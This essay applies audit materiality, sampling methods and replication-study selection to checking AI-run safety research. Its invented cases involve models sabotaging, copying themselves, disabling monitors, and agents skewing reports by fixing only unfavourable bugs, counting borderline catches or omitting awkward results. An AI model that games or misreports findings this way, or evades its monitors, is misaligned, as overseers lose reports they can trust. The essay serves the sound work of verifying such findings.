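For the warranty repairs, the PCAOB requires the auditor to count only the difference from the nearest reasonable estimate, so the error is $50,000, not $100,000. Every error in the table is below the $130,000 limit for a single account, but their total is above the $200,000 materiality threshold.

If the company corrects the $30,000 found in the invoices, the total falls to $180,000. This is still close enough to $200,000 that undetected errors could easily make up the difference, so the PCAOB expects the auditor to do more testing or to have the company correct more. The $180,000 may also be material on its own. After the correction, the company reports a profit of $3.97 million, but the remaining errors imply a true profit of $3.79 million. If the company's bank requires a profit of at least $3.9 million, the company has breached its loan terms and the reported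 profit doesn't show it.

Errors can be material even if they offset each other. The SEC staff gave the example of a company that materially overstates its revenue and overstates its expenses by the same amount. Its profit is correct, but its accounts are still materially misleading.

Setting a limit for each part that is lower than the limit for the whole makes an excessive total less likely but does not rule it out. The IAASB describes a company that reports the waste from four production sites, with overall materiality of 5,000 units. The limits are 3,000 units at each of the two riskier sites and 4,000 at each of the others, which add up to 14,000. The errors found are 2,550, 1,977 and 1,052 units at three sites and none at the fourth. Every site is within its limit, but the waste report is materially wrong because the errors total 5,579 units, more than the 5,000 allowed overall.

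### A material error in a safety finding

An auditor can add an inventory error to a warranty error because both are measured in money. Safety research findings such as a monitor's catch rate, a count of dangerous answers and a judgment about whether a test was realistic have no common unit. Sustainability reports have a similar problem, since they may cover emissions, injuries and recycled packaging, so the IAASB's guide to assessing them is closer to what a research checker needs. The guide accompanies *ISSA 5000*, a standard that takes effect in December 2026, according to the IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Frequently Asked Questions*.

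In one of the guide's examples, a company aims to make its packaging from at least 50% recycled material and reports 51%. An error of just over one percentage point would matter to readers because it could mean the company had missed its goal. The checker can therefore work out how large an error in the recycled weight or the total weight would bring the figure below 50%. The guide also notes that a percentage may be the wrong measure for deaths at a mine, since readers would probably regard even one death as material. But a company that discharges almost no water could misreport the amount by a large percentage without affecting anyone's decision.

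By the same reasoning, an error in a safety finding is material if correcting it, alone or together with other errors, would change a *named decision*. Naming a decision means writing down who decides, what the options are and what result would lead to each. An example is "The release committee will release the model if its monitor catches at least 90% of sabotage attempts, and will otherwise hold it back."

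This definition is narrower than the U.S. Supreme Court's test, which also covers facts that would weigh in the deliberations without changing the vote. The Court had a practical reason for not asking whether the vote would have changed, because nobody can determine that with certainty afterwards. A laboratory that writes down its rule beforehand can often find out by applying the rule to the corrected result. But the narrower definition leaves out errors that would only have made the committee hesitate. The laboratory can include these by also naming smaller decisions, such as whether to order another test before release.

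### A large error and a small one

Both of the following cases are invented.

A laboratory tests whether a model can copy itself to another server, and will withhold the model if it succeeds in 20% or more of the attempts. An agent reports 2 successes in 200 attempts, or 1%. A checker finds that the scoring script missed 6 more successes, so the true rate is 4%, four times the reported one. The laboratory would release the model at either rate, so the error is immaterial to that decision.

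In the other case, the release committee applies the 90% rule to the monitor described earlier, which flagged 460 of 500 sabotage attempts (92%), more than the 450 required. A checker finds that in 11 of those 460, the "saboteur" had crashed and the monitor had flagged the crash. The other 489 attempts are sound. If the 11 crashes count as failures to catch sabotage, 449 catches remain, or 89.8%, and the committee holds the model back.

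An auditor using the old 5% rule of thumb would have flagged the self-copying result but passed the monitor result, because its reported rate is only about 2.4% too high.

How the laboratory corrects an error can also determine whether the error is material. If the laboratory drops the 11 crashed attempts, the rate becomes 449 of 489, or 91.8%, and the model passes. A written rule therefore has to define both the threshold and what counts as an attempt.

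The immaterial error is still worth correcting, especially since the fix takes little work. The PCAOB tells auditors not to assume that an error is isolated, and the faulty script may have scored other tests. The error may also matter to someone else. If the previous model succeeded in 1% of attempts, the reported figure hides a fourfold increase, and a team deciding whether to start work on stronger server security might well have acted on that increase.

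A safety threshold makes errors in one direction matter more than errors in the other. If the agent had overlooked 30 genuine catches, the monitor's true rate would be 98% and the committee would still release the model. No number of overlooked catches would change the decision, but more than 10 false ones would. The checker can therefore spend most of the available time on the flagged attempts and look for reasons to reject them.

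That margin of 10 serves as overall materiality, and the checker can divide it as an auditor would. False catches might come from crashed saboteurs, duplicated attempts or instructions that revealed the answer. If the checker sets a limit of 6 for each cause and finds 5, 4 and 3 false catches, every count is within its limit, but the total of 12 is enough to reverse the decision. A spot check of 20 random logs would have about a 64% chance of including none of the 11 crashes.

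Even if the agent makes no mistakes, a monitor that catches exactly 90% of attempts in the long run would, by chance, catch 460 or more out of 500 about 8% of the time. To keep this risk below 5%, a laboratory would need to require at least 462 catches, and the original finding would fall short of that even before it was corrected.

### Statistical significance as a cut-off

Researchers also use a 5% threshold. They commonly call a result statistically significant only if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time, and they may leave out results that fall short. In 2011 the Supreme Court considered whether a company could leave out such results too. Investors had sued Matrixx, the maker of the cold remedy Zicam, for not disclosing reports that linked Zicam to loss of smell. A district court dismissed the case because the reports were not statistically significant,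 as the Appellate Strategist's *U.S. Supreme Court Rejects Statistical Significance as Requirement to Plead Materiality* (2011) recounts. The justices unanimously disagreed. They required an analysis of all the information available to investors, including the source, content and context of the reports, according to Pillsbury's *High Court Rejects Statistical Significance as Materiality Test*.

Suppose an agent finds that a new model disabled its monitor in 3 of 1,000 runs and the old model did so in none of 1,000. If both models were equally prone to this, all three cases would still come from the new model about one time in eight, so the difference is not statistically significant. But if the committee's rule is to investigate any such case before release, an agent that left the three cases out of its report for that reason would have made a material omission.

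### Whose decision counts

Different readers make different decisions, so an error can be material to one and not to another. For financial audits, the IAASB has auditors consider the common needs of users as a group and ignore individuals whose needs differ. It also lets auditors assume that users understand business and read the accounts with reasonable care. This works fairly well for investors, who mostly want to know about profits and risks, but readers of AI safety research, such as a release committee, a regulator and a member of the public, have less in common.

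The board's sustainability guide has a better answer for such cases. In its example, regulators would investigate or close a company's site only after 10 health and safety incidents, when investors and lenders would face a financial loss. People in the neighbouring community, who supply most of the workers, would reconsider working there after two, so the checker uses the lower limit of two. Likewise, if a regulator wanted to know whenever the monitor's catch rate fell below 91%, six false catches would be material to the regulator even though the release committee could tolerate ten.

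If a laboratory kept adding readers, however, almost any error would become material to someone, and the checkers would be overwhelmed by the trivia that worried the Supreme Court. The list of decisions therefore has to be limited, and whoever writes it has considerable power over which errors count as material. The IAASB advises checkers to ask whether a company consulted only stakeholders interested in its positive effects. A laboratory could similarly leave out the decisions its findings are least able to support, so someone outside the research team should approve the list.

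Including the public is harder, because a laboratory can name a regulator's decision more easily than a citizen's. In the IPSASB's *December 2025 CAG Report Back* (2026), a record of advice to the body that writes international accounting standards for governments, a participant named Winrow suggested that guidance on materiality discuss the decisions made by users, particularly the general public. So accountants who have long written for the public still see a need to spell out what decisions it makes.

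### Decisions that come later

An agent may produce a finding in March that nobody uses until a release decision in October. An auditor who checks the finding before anyone has named that decision can't use the definition of materiality to judge whether an error in it matters.

Auditors face a milder version of this problem when they plan before the year's figures are final, so they set a provisional amount and revise it later. A checker can similarly record how much error a finding could contain and still meet each of several plausible thresholds. With 460 catches in 500 attempts, 10 could be false and the finding would still meet a 90% threshold, while 60 could be false under an 80% threshold. A check thorough enough for the 80% threshold may not be enough for the 90% one, and the laboratory would then have to reopen the finding before relying on it. The laboratory should also list the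 errors it chose not to correct. The SEC staff warned that errors too small to matter in one year can accumulate and become material in a later one.

The reply depends on someone noticing that a new decision relies on an old finding. Researchers may also use a finding informally, for instance to drop a line of work, without recording it.

### Errors just under the limit

Levitt's complaint applies to any limit that the producer of the work knows. If agents receive rewards for monitors that reach 90%, they have a reason to find that their monitors reach it. A laboratory can hardly keep its release threshold secret from everyone who designs the tests.

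The SEC staff denied that errors below a limit are automatically safe to ignore. They thought investors would consider it significant if managers routinely misstated profit by just under the threshold, whatever the amount. A laboratory can likewise treat any deliberate distortion as material. But intent is hard to establish for an AI agent, so the checker has to rely more on patterns.

The PCAOB describes two kinds of management bias that also apply well to AI agents. Managers may correct the errors that reduce their profit and leave those that increase it, and they may choose estimates that are each reasonable but all favour the same side. An agent could likewise fix the bugs that lower a monitor's score and leave those that raise it. Or suppose that 12 of the monitor's 460 catches were borderline and the agent counted them all. Each choice may be defensible, but if each case was equally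 likely to go either way, the chance that all 12 would favour the monitor is 1 in 4,096.

A laboratory can also look at many results together. If 40 monitors scored between 90% and 91% and only five between 89% and 90%, the jump at the 90% threshold would be suspicious. It could be innocent, since a team may keep improving a monitor until it passes and then stop. To find out, the laboratory could ask someone who does not know the scores or the threshold to rescore the borderline attempts.

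## How seven UK audit firms sample in practice

Auditing standards leave sample sizes to the auditor's judgment, so each firm sets its own. For its *Thematic Review Audit Sampling* (2023), the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates UK auditors, compared the methods of seven firms: PwC, Deloitte, KPMG, EY, Mazars, BDO and Grant Thornton. FRC staff also read working papers from eight inspections then under way and reviewed sampling problems from the previous year's inspections. Eight inspections can show which mistakes occur, but are too few to show how common they are.

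Most of the firms built their methods on the AICPA's sampling guide. Three firms changed little, and four added substantial guidance of their own. An audit team typically enters the population's value, the materiality and the level of risk into the firm's calculator, and uses drop-down boxes to indicate how much evidence it already has. The calculator then gives a sample size.

### Sampling pounds instead of invoices

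An ordinary random sample gives a £50 invoice the same chance of selection as a £50,000 one. Monetary unit sampling treats each pound as an item, so the £50,000 invoice is a thousand times as likely to be picked. *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies* (Christensen, Elder and Glover, 2015) surveyed six large international firms and found that monetary unit sampling was the dominant method for testing amounts. In the FRC's review, one firm preferred it because teams can apply it more consistently, and five left the choice to their teams.

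The FRC entered the same case into every firm's calculator. The population was worth £31.5 million and performance materiality, which serves here as the tolerable misstatement, was £1.2 million. The risk was significant, and the auditor had no evidence from controls or other tests. With monetary unit sampling, an auditor could proceed as follows:

1. The auditor divides the tolerable misstatement by 3.0, the factor for 95% confidence when no errors are expected. The result, £400,000, is the sampling interval.
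2. The auditor lists the invoices and keeps a running total of their values.
3. The auditor picks a random starting point within the first £400,000, say the 137,000th pound, and then takes every 400,000th pound after it. This gives 79 selections.
4. The auditor examines the whole of each invoice that contains a selected pound.
5. The auditor projects any errors onto the rest of the population.

If the first four invoices are for £90,000, £60,000, £350,000 and £45,000, the 137,000th pound falls in the second and the 537,000th in the fourth. The £350,000 invoice is not selected, although it had an 87.5% chance. An invoice of £400,000 or more is always selected, because it is at least as large as the interval.

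Suppose a selected invoice shows £20,000 but should show £15,000. It is overstated by 25%, and it represents an interval of £400,000, so the projected error is £100,000. For an invoice larger than the interval, the auditor counts only the actual error.

The factor of 3.0 comes from the same reasoning as the earlier samples of 59 and 60 items. If £1.2 million of the £31.5 million is wrong, 3.8% of the pounds are wrong, and 79 randomly chosen pounds would all miss them about 4.7% of the time. The shortcut is

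n = (population / tolerable misstatement) × 3.0

which gives 26.25 × 3.0 = 78.75, or 79 items. (The 3.0 is −ln(0.05), rounded.) The firms' calculators gave between 71 and 79. The FRC lists the population as 27 times performance materiality, but this is a rounded figure, and using it would give 81 items. A sample of 71 implies a factor of 2.7, or about 93% confidence, if that firm also expected no errors.

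The firms agree closely here partly because the scenario leaves them little to judge. Christensen and colleagues found that two of their six firms often planned for no errors, while another allowed for errors of 20% of the tolerable misstatement. The choice matters because a sample planned for no errors leaves no room for any. With 79 clean items, the auditor can be 95% confident that the total error is at most £1.2 million. The single £5,000 error above raises that limit to about £1.37 million, which exceeds the tolerable misstatement.

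Monetary unit sampling is also much better at finding overstated items than understated ones. An invoice recorded at £1,000 that should be £100,000 has only a 1-in-400 chance of selection. A laboratory would have the same problem if it picked findings in proportion to their *decision weight*, the share of a safety conclusion that rests on each. If someone mistakenly gave an important finding a low weight, checkers would probably never examine it. A separate sample that ignores the weights would give them a better chance of catching the mistake.

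### How much confidence the firms require

The firms require less confidence where they see less risk. The table shows the FRC's summary of these requirements. The last two columns apply the formula above to the same £31.5 million population, as if the sample were the only evidence.

| Risk rating | Confidence required | Factor, no errors expected | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant | 90–95% | 2.3–3.0 | 61–79 |
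| High | 80–90% | 1.6–2.3 | 43–61 |
| Medium | 70% | 1.2 | 32 |
| Low | 33–50% | 0.4–0.7 | 11–19 |

A 95% confidence level means that the sample has a 95% chance of revealing an error if the balance is materially misstated. The FRC incorrectly explains it as a 95% probability that the balance is not materially misstated. Like audit risk, the confidence level does not give the chance that a balance is wrong after passing.

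That distinction helps to explain why a firm might accept 33% confidence, at which a test misses two material errors in three. Suppose 2% of low-risk balances and 40% of significant-risk balances are materially wrong, and the auditor tests them at 33% and 95% confidence respectively. Among the balances that pass, about 1.3% of the low-risk ones and 3.2% of the significant-risk ones are wrong, so the low-risk group is still safer despite the weaker test. But if the auditor wrongly rates a significant-risk balance as low-risk and tests it at 33%, it still has about a 31% chance of being wrong if it passes. A laboratory that only lightly spot-checks its "routine" findings depends just as heavily on having rated them correctly.

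### Does 60% plus 30% make 90%?

The sample rarely has to provide all the required confidence. The firms commonly credit analytical procedures with 40% to 60%, and data analytics, in which software examines a whole set of transactions, with 20% to 60%. Credit for controls is usually all or nothing. The FRC acknowledges these figures are hard to set, because confidence levels come from sampling statistics and the other tests are not samples.

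The FRC's diagram of how the evidence combines shows a high-risk balance that needs 90% confidence. It assigns 60% to controls and 30% to the detailed test, with plus signs between the kinds of evidence. The FRC's web version of the review also states that 60% + 30% matches the required 90%, but that sentence is not in the original PDF. An AI tool converted the PDF into the web version, and the FRC warns that no person has verified the result. Adding the percentages is still the natural reading of the diagram, which has no figures for the other two kinds of evidence.

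Confidence levels are combined by multiplying the remaining risks, as in the audit risk model. Adding the confidence levels instead would give two tests at 60% each a combined confidence of 120%. If 100 balances each contain a material error and the controls catch 60 of them, 40 remain. A test with 30% confidence catches 12 of those 40, which leaves 28 errors undetected (0.40 × 0.70 = 0.28) and a combined confidence of 72%.

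To reach 90%, the detailed test would have to catch 30 of the 40 errors that got past the controls, which requires 75% confidence. For the £31.5 million population, that means testing 37 items, compared with 10 at 30% confidence. If the detailed test stayed at 30%, a single further test would need to supply about 64% confidence to reach 90% overall, which is more than the firms' usual maximum for either analytical procedures or data analytics.

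The diagram is a generic illustration, and the FRC does not report that any firm's calculator adds percentages, but the mistake is easy to make. A laboratory that added 60% for its automated code review to 30% for a spot check would have the same shortfall, and a larger one if both tended to miss the same flaws.

### What went wrong in the files

Several audit teams claimed more evidence from other work than they had obtained, and so tested too few items to support a conclusion. They usually didn't explain why they thought the other work justified a smaller sample. In two cases, the team tested more items than it needed. Some teams were reluctant to reduce a sample even when they had good evidence from other work.

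In several files, the calculator listed the selection method as "Random", but the team had picked the items *haphazardly*, meaning by hand and without a structured method. People who pick by hand can favour certain items without noticing, so the errors they find may not represent the population. Someone who scrolls through a list of findings and clicks on 60 of them is also selecting haphazardly. A random number generator avoids this problem with almost no effort, and all seven firms agreed to consider making random selection their clearly preferred method.

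Teams rarely recorded why they had chosen their key items. When they did, they generally cited size, for example choosing every item above half of performance materiality, without explaining why they used half. In the common scenario, half is £600,000. Monetary unit sampling with an interval of £400,000 would select every invoice above that amount anyway, so the rule would add nothing. An auditor would gain more by picking out a £5,000 sale to a company owned by a director. One team in the FRC's review did choose items by risk and documented its reasons well.

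The FRC also found confusion about what a sample was for. An auditor might need 40 invoices to test the amounts but only 15 to test whether the report listing the invoices is complete. One sample can serve both purposes if the auditor tests all 40 amounts, but some teams drew only the smaller sample and used it for both. A laboratory could make the same mistake by confirming that 15 log files are genuine and treating that as a test of the conclusions drawn from them.

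Christensen and colleagues also heard about problems that arose after teams had drawn their samples. Some teams ignored errors because they were small, without realising that they could project to a material amount. Firms also disagreed about whether a team may treat an error as a one-off and leave it out of the projection. One firm prohibited this, while teams at another did it less than half of the time and did not have to consult anyone outside the team.

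Two of the six firms let a team double its sample after a control fails once, and accept the control if no more failures appear. With a planned sample of 22 and a true failure rate of 10%, this rule raises the chance of accepting the control from 9.8% to 12.2%.

Some firms struggled at first to explain to the FRC how their methods followed from statistical models, often because the original work was decades old. Three relied very heavily on their global head offices for answers.

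### How often audits lack enough evidence

In the United States, the PCAOB inspects audits and counts those in which the firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the rates for the six largest firms.

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Deficient audits in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
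| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% | 3 of 64 |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% | 3 of 64 |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% | 6 of 64 |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% | 8 of 64 |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% | 9 of 27 |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% | 10 of 29 |

The first four firms, the Big Four, had a combined rate of 8% in 2025, down from 20% the year before. A company's accounts can be right even if the audit was deficient. The Center for Audit Quality, the auditors' trade body, counted only one restatement across all 312 audits (CAQ (2026)). Inspectors see the auditor's files but not the company's books, so they often cannot tell whether an unsupported opinion is also wrong. Similarly, someone who spot-checks a safety finding and sees that its evidence is thin often cannot tell whether the finding is wrong.

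A few of these failures came from sampling itself. In one case from the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection BDO USA, P.C.* (2026), BDO tested too few loans because it had relied on a control without testing whether the loan data used in that control were accurate. The FRC found the same pattern in several of its inspections, where auditors relied too heavily on one check and so made the next one too small.

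Inspectors choose most audits for their risk, so the 8% is not an estimate for all Big Four audits. At three of the four firms, they chose 144 audits by risk and 36 at random, according to the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP*, *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* and *2025 Inspection Ernst & Young LLP* (all 2026). All 14 deficient audits were among the 144. That suggests the risk ratings identify the audits more likely to be deficient, although with only 36 random audits, all clean, the deficiency rate could still be as high as about 8%. The contrast was weaker at BDO, where 8 of the 22 audits chosen by risk were deficient, as were 2 of the other 7.

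British results are less encouraging about risk ratings. The FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* found that 79% of 116 audits needed no more than limited improvements, with 83% at the six largest firms and 46% at the rest. At the largest six, the FRC added a sample of lower-risk audits that it would not normally have chosen, and found no significant difference in quality between them and the high-risk ones. The FRC also selects audits for their importance to the market, so a high-risk audit is not necessarily a badly done one. The FRC could make this comparison only because it took the extra sample, and a laboratory that checks only the findings it considers risky will not learn whether its risk ratings are accurate.

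George Kramer, a former PCAOB lawyer, is sceptical of the sharp American improvement. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), he argues that the earlier trend would have led to a rate of 14% to 17%, not 8%. He puts the probability that chance explains the fall in the Big Four's rate at 1 in 14,000. EY attributes its results to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. Kramer suspects that the PCAOB or the SEC removed some of the inspectors' findings after leadership changed at both, but he admits that this is speculation about a confidential process.

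Outsiders cannot settle the dispute from the rates alone, because reported deficiencies can fall when audit work improves or when inspectors become more lenient. A laboratory would face the same doubt if its checkers began to find fewer flaws in agents' research. To find out why, it could mix old and new findings, hide their dates and have the same checkers examine them all by the same rules.

### Scanning every transaction

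Auditors may not need to test a sample of 79 invoices if software can examine all 100,000. Some of the firms told the FRC that they were relying less on sampling, mostly in tests of revenue, and one expected sampling to become a last resort. Others still relied mainly on samples because their clients' data were too poor for the software or they could not recruit people with the right skills.

Examining every item removes sampling risk, but only for the question that the software tests. A program might check every invoice against orders and shipping records and find all those missing either document. But if an employee invented a customer and forged the invoice, order and shipping record, the three would match. This helps explain why the firms credit data analytics with at most 60% confidence even though it covers the whole population.

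The data can also be wrong at the source. In another BDO audit, a company calculated revenue from customer activity recorded in computer systems whose basic controls were known to be ineffective. The PCAOB found that BDO had not done enough to test the accuracy of the activity data it used. Scanning every record would not have helped, because they all came from the same unreliable systems.

Someone also has to deal with the exceptions. If a program wrongly flags 1% of 100,000 sound invoices, it produces 1,000 false alarms. An auditor who cannot examine every exception has to sample them or refine the program to flag fewer, which may make it miss some real errors.

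The case against sampling has become stronger since 2023. AI systems can now read contracts and delivery notes in addition to matching numbers, so they can test every invoice in some of the detailed ways that auditors used to reserve for a sample. An auditor still needs to know how often such a system is wrong. Running it on more invoices won't show this, so the auditor has to check some of its results by other means.

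In AI-run research, the equivalent of a full scan is an automated check on every finding. Suppose 9,500 of 10,000 findings pass, and people then examine a random 59 of those in depth and find no flaws. At best, this result supports the familiar 5% limit, so as many as 474 of the findings that passed the check could still be flawed.

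## How replication projects chose which studies to repeat

Auditors seldom learn how many errors a sample missed, because nobody rechecks most of the accounts that pass. Scientists know more about what rechecking finds, because several large projects since the early 2010s have repeated published studies to see how many of the results hold up. Each project could repeat only a small sample of the literature, so how well its findings apply to the rest depends on how it chose the studies.

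Terminology varies between fields. The Institute for Replication, a network of researchers who recheck published work, defines its terms in *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (2026). A result is *reproducible* if the original data and code give the published numbers, *robust* if it survives other reasonable analyses of the same data, and *replicable* if it holds in new data. Reproduction in this sense is what earlier sections called a rerun of the producer's code.

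### Four projects and their samples

The Open Science Collaboration published the Reproducibility Project: Psychology in 2015, and Errington and colleagues reported the main results of the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology in 2021. FORRT's *Choosing the Target Study* explains that the organisers of both projects first decided to measure the reliability of a body of work and then looked for studies to repeat.

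Two newer projects, the Institute for Replication's and SCORE, published results in *Nature* in April 2026. DARPA, the US defence research agency, funded SCORE to test ways of judging how far to trust a research claim. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports SCORE's replications.

| Project | Population | Selection rule | Attempted and completed | Main result |
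|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology (2015) | 488 articles from 2008 in three journals | Volunteers picked from 158 articles that the organisers released in batches | 113 replications begun, 100 completed | 36% of replications were statistically significant, against 97% of the originals |
| Cancer biology (2021) | Prominent cancer papers from 2010 to 2012 | The organisers took 53 papers with high citation and readership counts | 193 experiments planned, 50 completed | 46% of 112 effects passed more of five tests than they failed |
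| SCORE (2026) | Papers from 2009 to 2018 in 62 social science journals | Random draw of 3,900 papers, 1,500 of them eligible, then matching to willing teams | 198 papers begun, 164 completed | 49% of papers replicated |
| Institute for Replication (2026) | Articles from 2022 and 2023 in 12 economics and political science journals | Most teams chose their own article | First 110 articles completed | 85% reproducible; 72% of significant estimates robust |

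The psychology volunteers chose articles that suited their skills and equipment, and usually repeated the last experiment in the article. The 36% replication rate therefore describes studies that volunteers found practical to repeat. Teams were less likely to choose an experiment that needed a rare group of patients, and the 100 completed replications don't show whether such experiments are more or less reliable than the others.

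### The cancer experiments that nobody finished

The cancer project lost far more of its sample, finishing 50 of 193 experiments, or 26%. None of the 193 was described fully enough in print for the team to design a replication without asking the original authors. For about a third of the experiments, the authors did not reply or gave no useful help. The team dropped others because of cost and delay.

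Suppose that the 46% success rate for effects also held for whole experiments, so that 23 of the 50 succeeded. The success rate for the full plan would then be 12% if all 143 unfinished experiments would have failed, and 86% if all would have succeeded. An auditor who followed the usual rule for missing documents in a test of controls would report the 12%. That seems too harsh here, since an experiment that ran out of money may have been sound. But the 46% is reliable only if the unfinished experiments resemble the finished ones, and they might not, because researchers who keep poor records may also make more mistakes.

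A hypothetical example illustrates the size of the bias. A laboratory has 200 findings, half of them with complete logs. Of the findings with complete logs, 90% are sound, compared with 60% of the rest, so the true rate is 75%. Checkers try to replicate all 200 but complete only 80 of the well-documented findings and 20 of the others. Of these 100, 72 + 12 = 84 are sound. The laboratory would report 84% instead of 75%, and the error would be just as large with ten times as many findings.

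### Random at the start, but not at the end

SCORE's organisers selected papers more carefully, drawing 3,900 at random within journals and years to represent the literature. They then had to find teams with the right expertise, money and interest, and Tyner and colleagues write that at this point "random sampling is lost". Psychology supplied 25% of the eligible papers but 35% of those whose replications were completed.

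The 95% confidence interval around the 49% runs from 44% to 55%. It accounts for chance but not for the teams' preferences in choosing papers. Comparing the project's two phases gives a weak check on those preferences. Teams completed 139 of 600 eligible papers (23%) in the first phase and only 25 of 900 (3%) in the second, where they could be much choosier. If they had strongly favoured papers likely to replicate, the second phase might have shown a higher success rate. The rates were similar, at 49.5% in the first phase and 48.0% in the second, but with only 25 papers in the second phase, a difference of 15 points could easily go unnoticed.

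The figure also depends on what counts as success. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 different measures, and the success rate ranged from 29% to 75%. The lowest rate came from checking whether the original effect fell within the replication's margin of error, and the highest from pooling the old and new data. Pooling makes success more likely because every original result in the sample was positive.

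A failed replication does not prove that the original study was in error. The replications had a median 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original one, but the effects they found were much smaller, with a median correlation of 0.10 instead of 0.25. The median sample size was 545 participants, and by a standard calculation, a study of that size detects a true correlation of 0.10 only about 65% of the time. Some of the failed replications were therefore probably testing real but small effects. A successful replication can also mislead, because reusing the original materials can repeat the original flaw, and SCORE's teams used those materials whenever they could get them.

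A replication rate is therefore a poor substitute for an error rate. To measure the error rate of AI-run research, a checker must set a materiality threshold before the work starts, specifying how far a new result can differ from the original before it counts against the finding.

### When the checkers choose

The Institute for Replication organised 11 one-day "replication games", at which small teams picked an article from a shortlist of about five, and its editors recruited other checkers directly. It did not try to draw a random sample, and only 14% of teams had no choice of article. When asked why they chose their article, 45% of teams mentioned the methods, 36% the journal and about 25% how long the work would take.

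All 12 journals require authors to share their data and code, so the Institute for Replication regards its 85% figure as an optimistic upper bound. Saunders points out in *Half the Building Is Still Standing* that SCORE's figure for the same kind of test was 53.6%. Saunders attributes much of the gap to the sharing rules that journals adopted after SCORE's papers came out. The Institute's data fit this explanation: the share of papers in its target journals with a replication package rose from 59% in 2014 to nearly 90% in 2021–2023. A laboratory could probably get a similar gain with little effort by accepting agents' findings only when they come with the code and data.

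Only 3.6% of teams said they chose an article because they distrusted it. Teams with more coding experience found less robust results, which is a bigger concern for anyone who plans to use such rates. Choosing weaker articles doesn't seem to explain this, because experienced teams were less likely than others to pick an article they doubted. The Institute thinks that experienced checkers notice more, and that the 72% would have been lower if every article had had an equally skilled team. If so, the 72% partly reflects the skill of the checkers.

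### Replication value

None of these rules is based on which replication would do the most good. In *Deciding What to Replicate*, Isager, van Aert and colleagues (2021) reviewed the reasons researchers gave in 68 replication reports. Researchers cited the importance of the topic in 52 reports, uncertainty about the result in 51, their own interests in 16, and cost in only 4.

Their model combines the two common reasons. A claim has a value V, which is how much it is worth to know for certain whether the claim is true, and an uncertainty U, which runs from 0 (certainly true or certainly false) to 1 (equally likely to be either). Before a replication, the claim's expected usefulness is V × (1 − U). If a perfect replication removed all the uncertainty, the usefulness would rise to V. The difference is the *replication value*:

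RV = V − V × (1 − U) = V × U

The model leaves open how to turn a probability into U. A simple choice that fits the definition is U = 1 − |2p − 1|, where p is the probability that the claim is true. Take two invented findings:

- Finding A is that a monitor catches at least 90% of sabotage attempts. A release decision depends on it, so V = 1.0. Earlier tests agree with it, and p = 0.95. Then U = 0.10 and RV = 0.10.
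- Finding B is that removing certain documents from the training data makes a model less deceptive. Researchers would use it to plan further work, so V = 0.4. The evidence is mixed, and p = 0.60. Then U = 0.80 and RV = 0.32.

The formula puts B first, although A matters two and a half times as much. An auditor would object because A could decide a release by itself, which makes it a key item to be examined regardless of its odds. The formula would also put A first if p for A fell below 0.84, or if knowing the truth about A were worth more than eight times as much as knowing the truth about B. That ratio does not seem excessive when the alternative is releasing a model that nobody can monitor. Most of the disagreement is about V, for which nobody has a good measure.

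The approaches differ in how they treat claims that are probably wrong. An auditor worries more about an account the more likely it is to be wrong, whereas replication value peaks when a finding has a 50% chance of being true (p = 0.5) and falls on either side. A finding with a 5% chance of being true therefore scores no higher than one with a 95% chance. This makes sense if people act on their beliefs, because a laboratory that thinks a finding is almost certainly false should stop using it rather than replicate it. It makes less sense if other teams don't share the doubt and still rely on the finding.

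Isager and colleagues warn that the scores are good only for ranking. A real replication never removes all uncertainty, so B's score of 0.32 does not mean that replicating B would be 3.2 times as useful as replicating A. They also suggest looking for the greatest gain per dollar. Using days instead of dollars, if A took 4 days to replicate and B took 20, A would rank first, with a gain of 0.025 per day compared with 0.016 for B. But this calculation depends on the size of the scores and not just their order, so it is reliable only if a replication would remove about the same fraction of the uncertainty in both cases.

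### A formula that runs on public data

To make the idea usable, Isager, van 't Veer and Lakens (2025), in *Replication value as a function of citation impact and sample size*, replaced V with a paper's citations per year and U with a function of its sample size n:

RV = citations / (age in years + 1) × 1/√n

A two-year-old paper with 60 citations and 100 participants scores 20 × 0.1 = 2.0. An eight-year-old paper with 90 citations and 16 participants scores 10 × 0.25 = 2.5, so it ranks higher. The three authors intend the score to produce a shortlist for people to examine in depth, and they do not recommend using it without further validation. Citations reflect habit and reputation as well as importance, and sample size does not show whether a study was well designed.

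The second weakness would be severe in AI-run research. Participants cost money, so in psychology a large sample at least indicates effort. An agent can run a sabotage test 50,000 times instead of 500 in an afternoon, which cuts the score to a tenth even if every run shares the same flaw. Citation counts are easier to replace, because a laboratory can count the decisions and later findings that depend on a result.

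Some psychologists doubt that replicators need a formula for choosing studies. Zwaan and colleagues, whom Isager and colleagues quote, argue that curiosity and expertise should guide replication, as they guide original research. This is reasonable in a science with thousands of independent researchers, whose interests together span many topics. A laboratory with a dozen checkers and a release date has less reason to trust that its checkers' interests will cover what matters.

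### What only a random sample can estimate

When a rule picks the most valuable or most doubtful findings to replicate, their failure rate can't be taken as the rate for all findings. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 findings. Among the 200 with the highest replication value, 30% are flawed, and among the other 800, 5% are, so the overall rate is 10%. If the checkers replicate the top 50 and those are typical of the 200, they find about 15 flawed ones. That is a good use of their time, since a random 50 would have turned up about five. But a manager who reads "30% of replicated findings failed" and applies that rate to all 1,000 will overstate the problem threefold. A laboratory whose checkers prefer quick, tidy replications could just as easily understate it.

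Only a random sample of findings supports an estimate of the overall failure rate, but even a small sample is useful. If checkers replicate 20 randomly chosen findings and all 20 hold up, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 14% of all findings would fail the same test.

### Predicting which findings will fail

Choosing studies by value requires an estimate of p before anyone runs the replication. That estimate would serve the same purpose as an auditor's risk assessment, so its accuracy matters.

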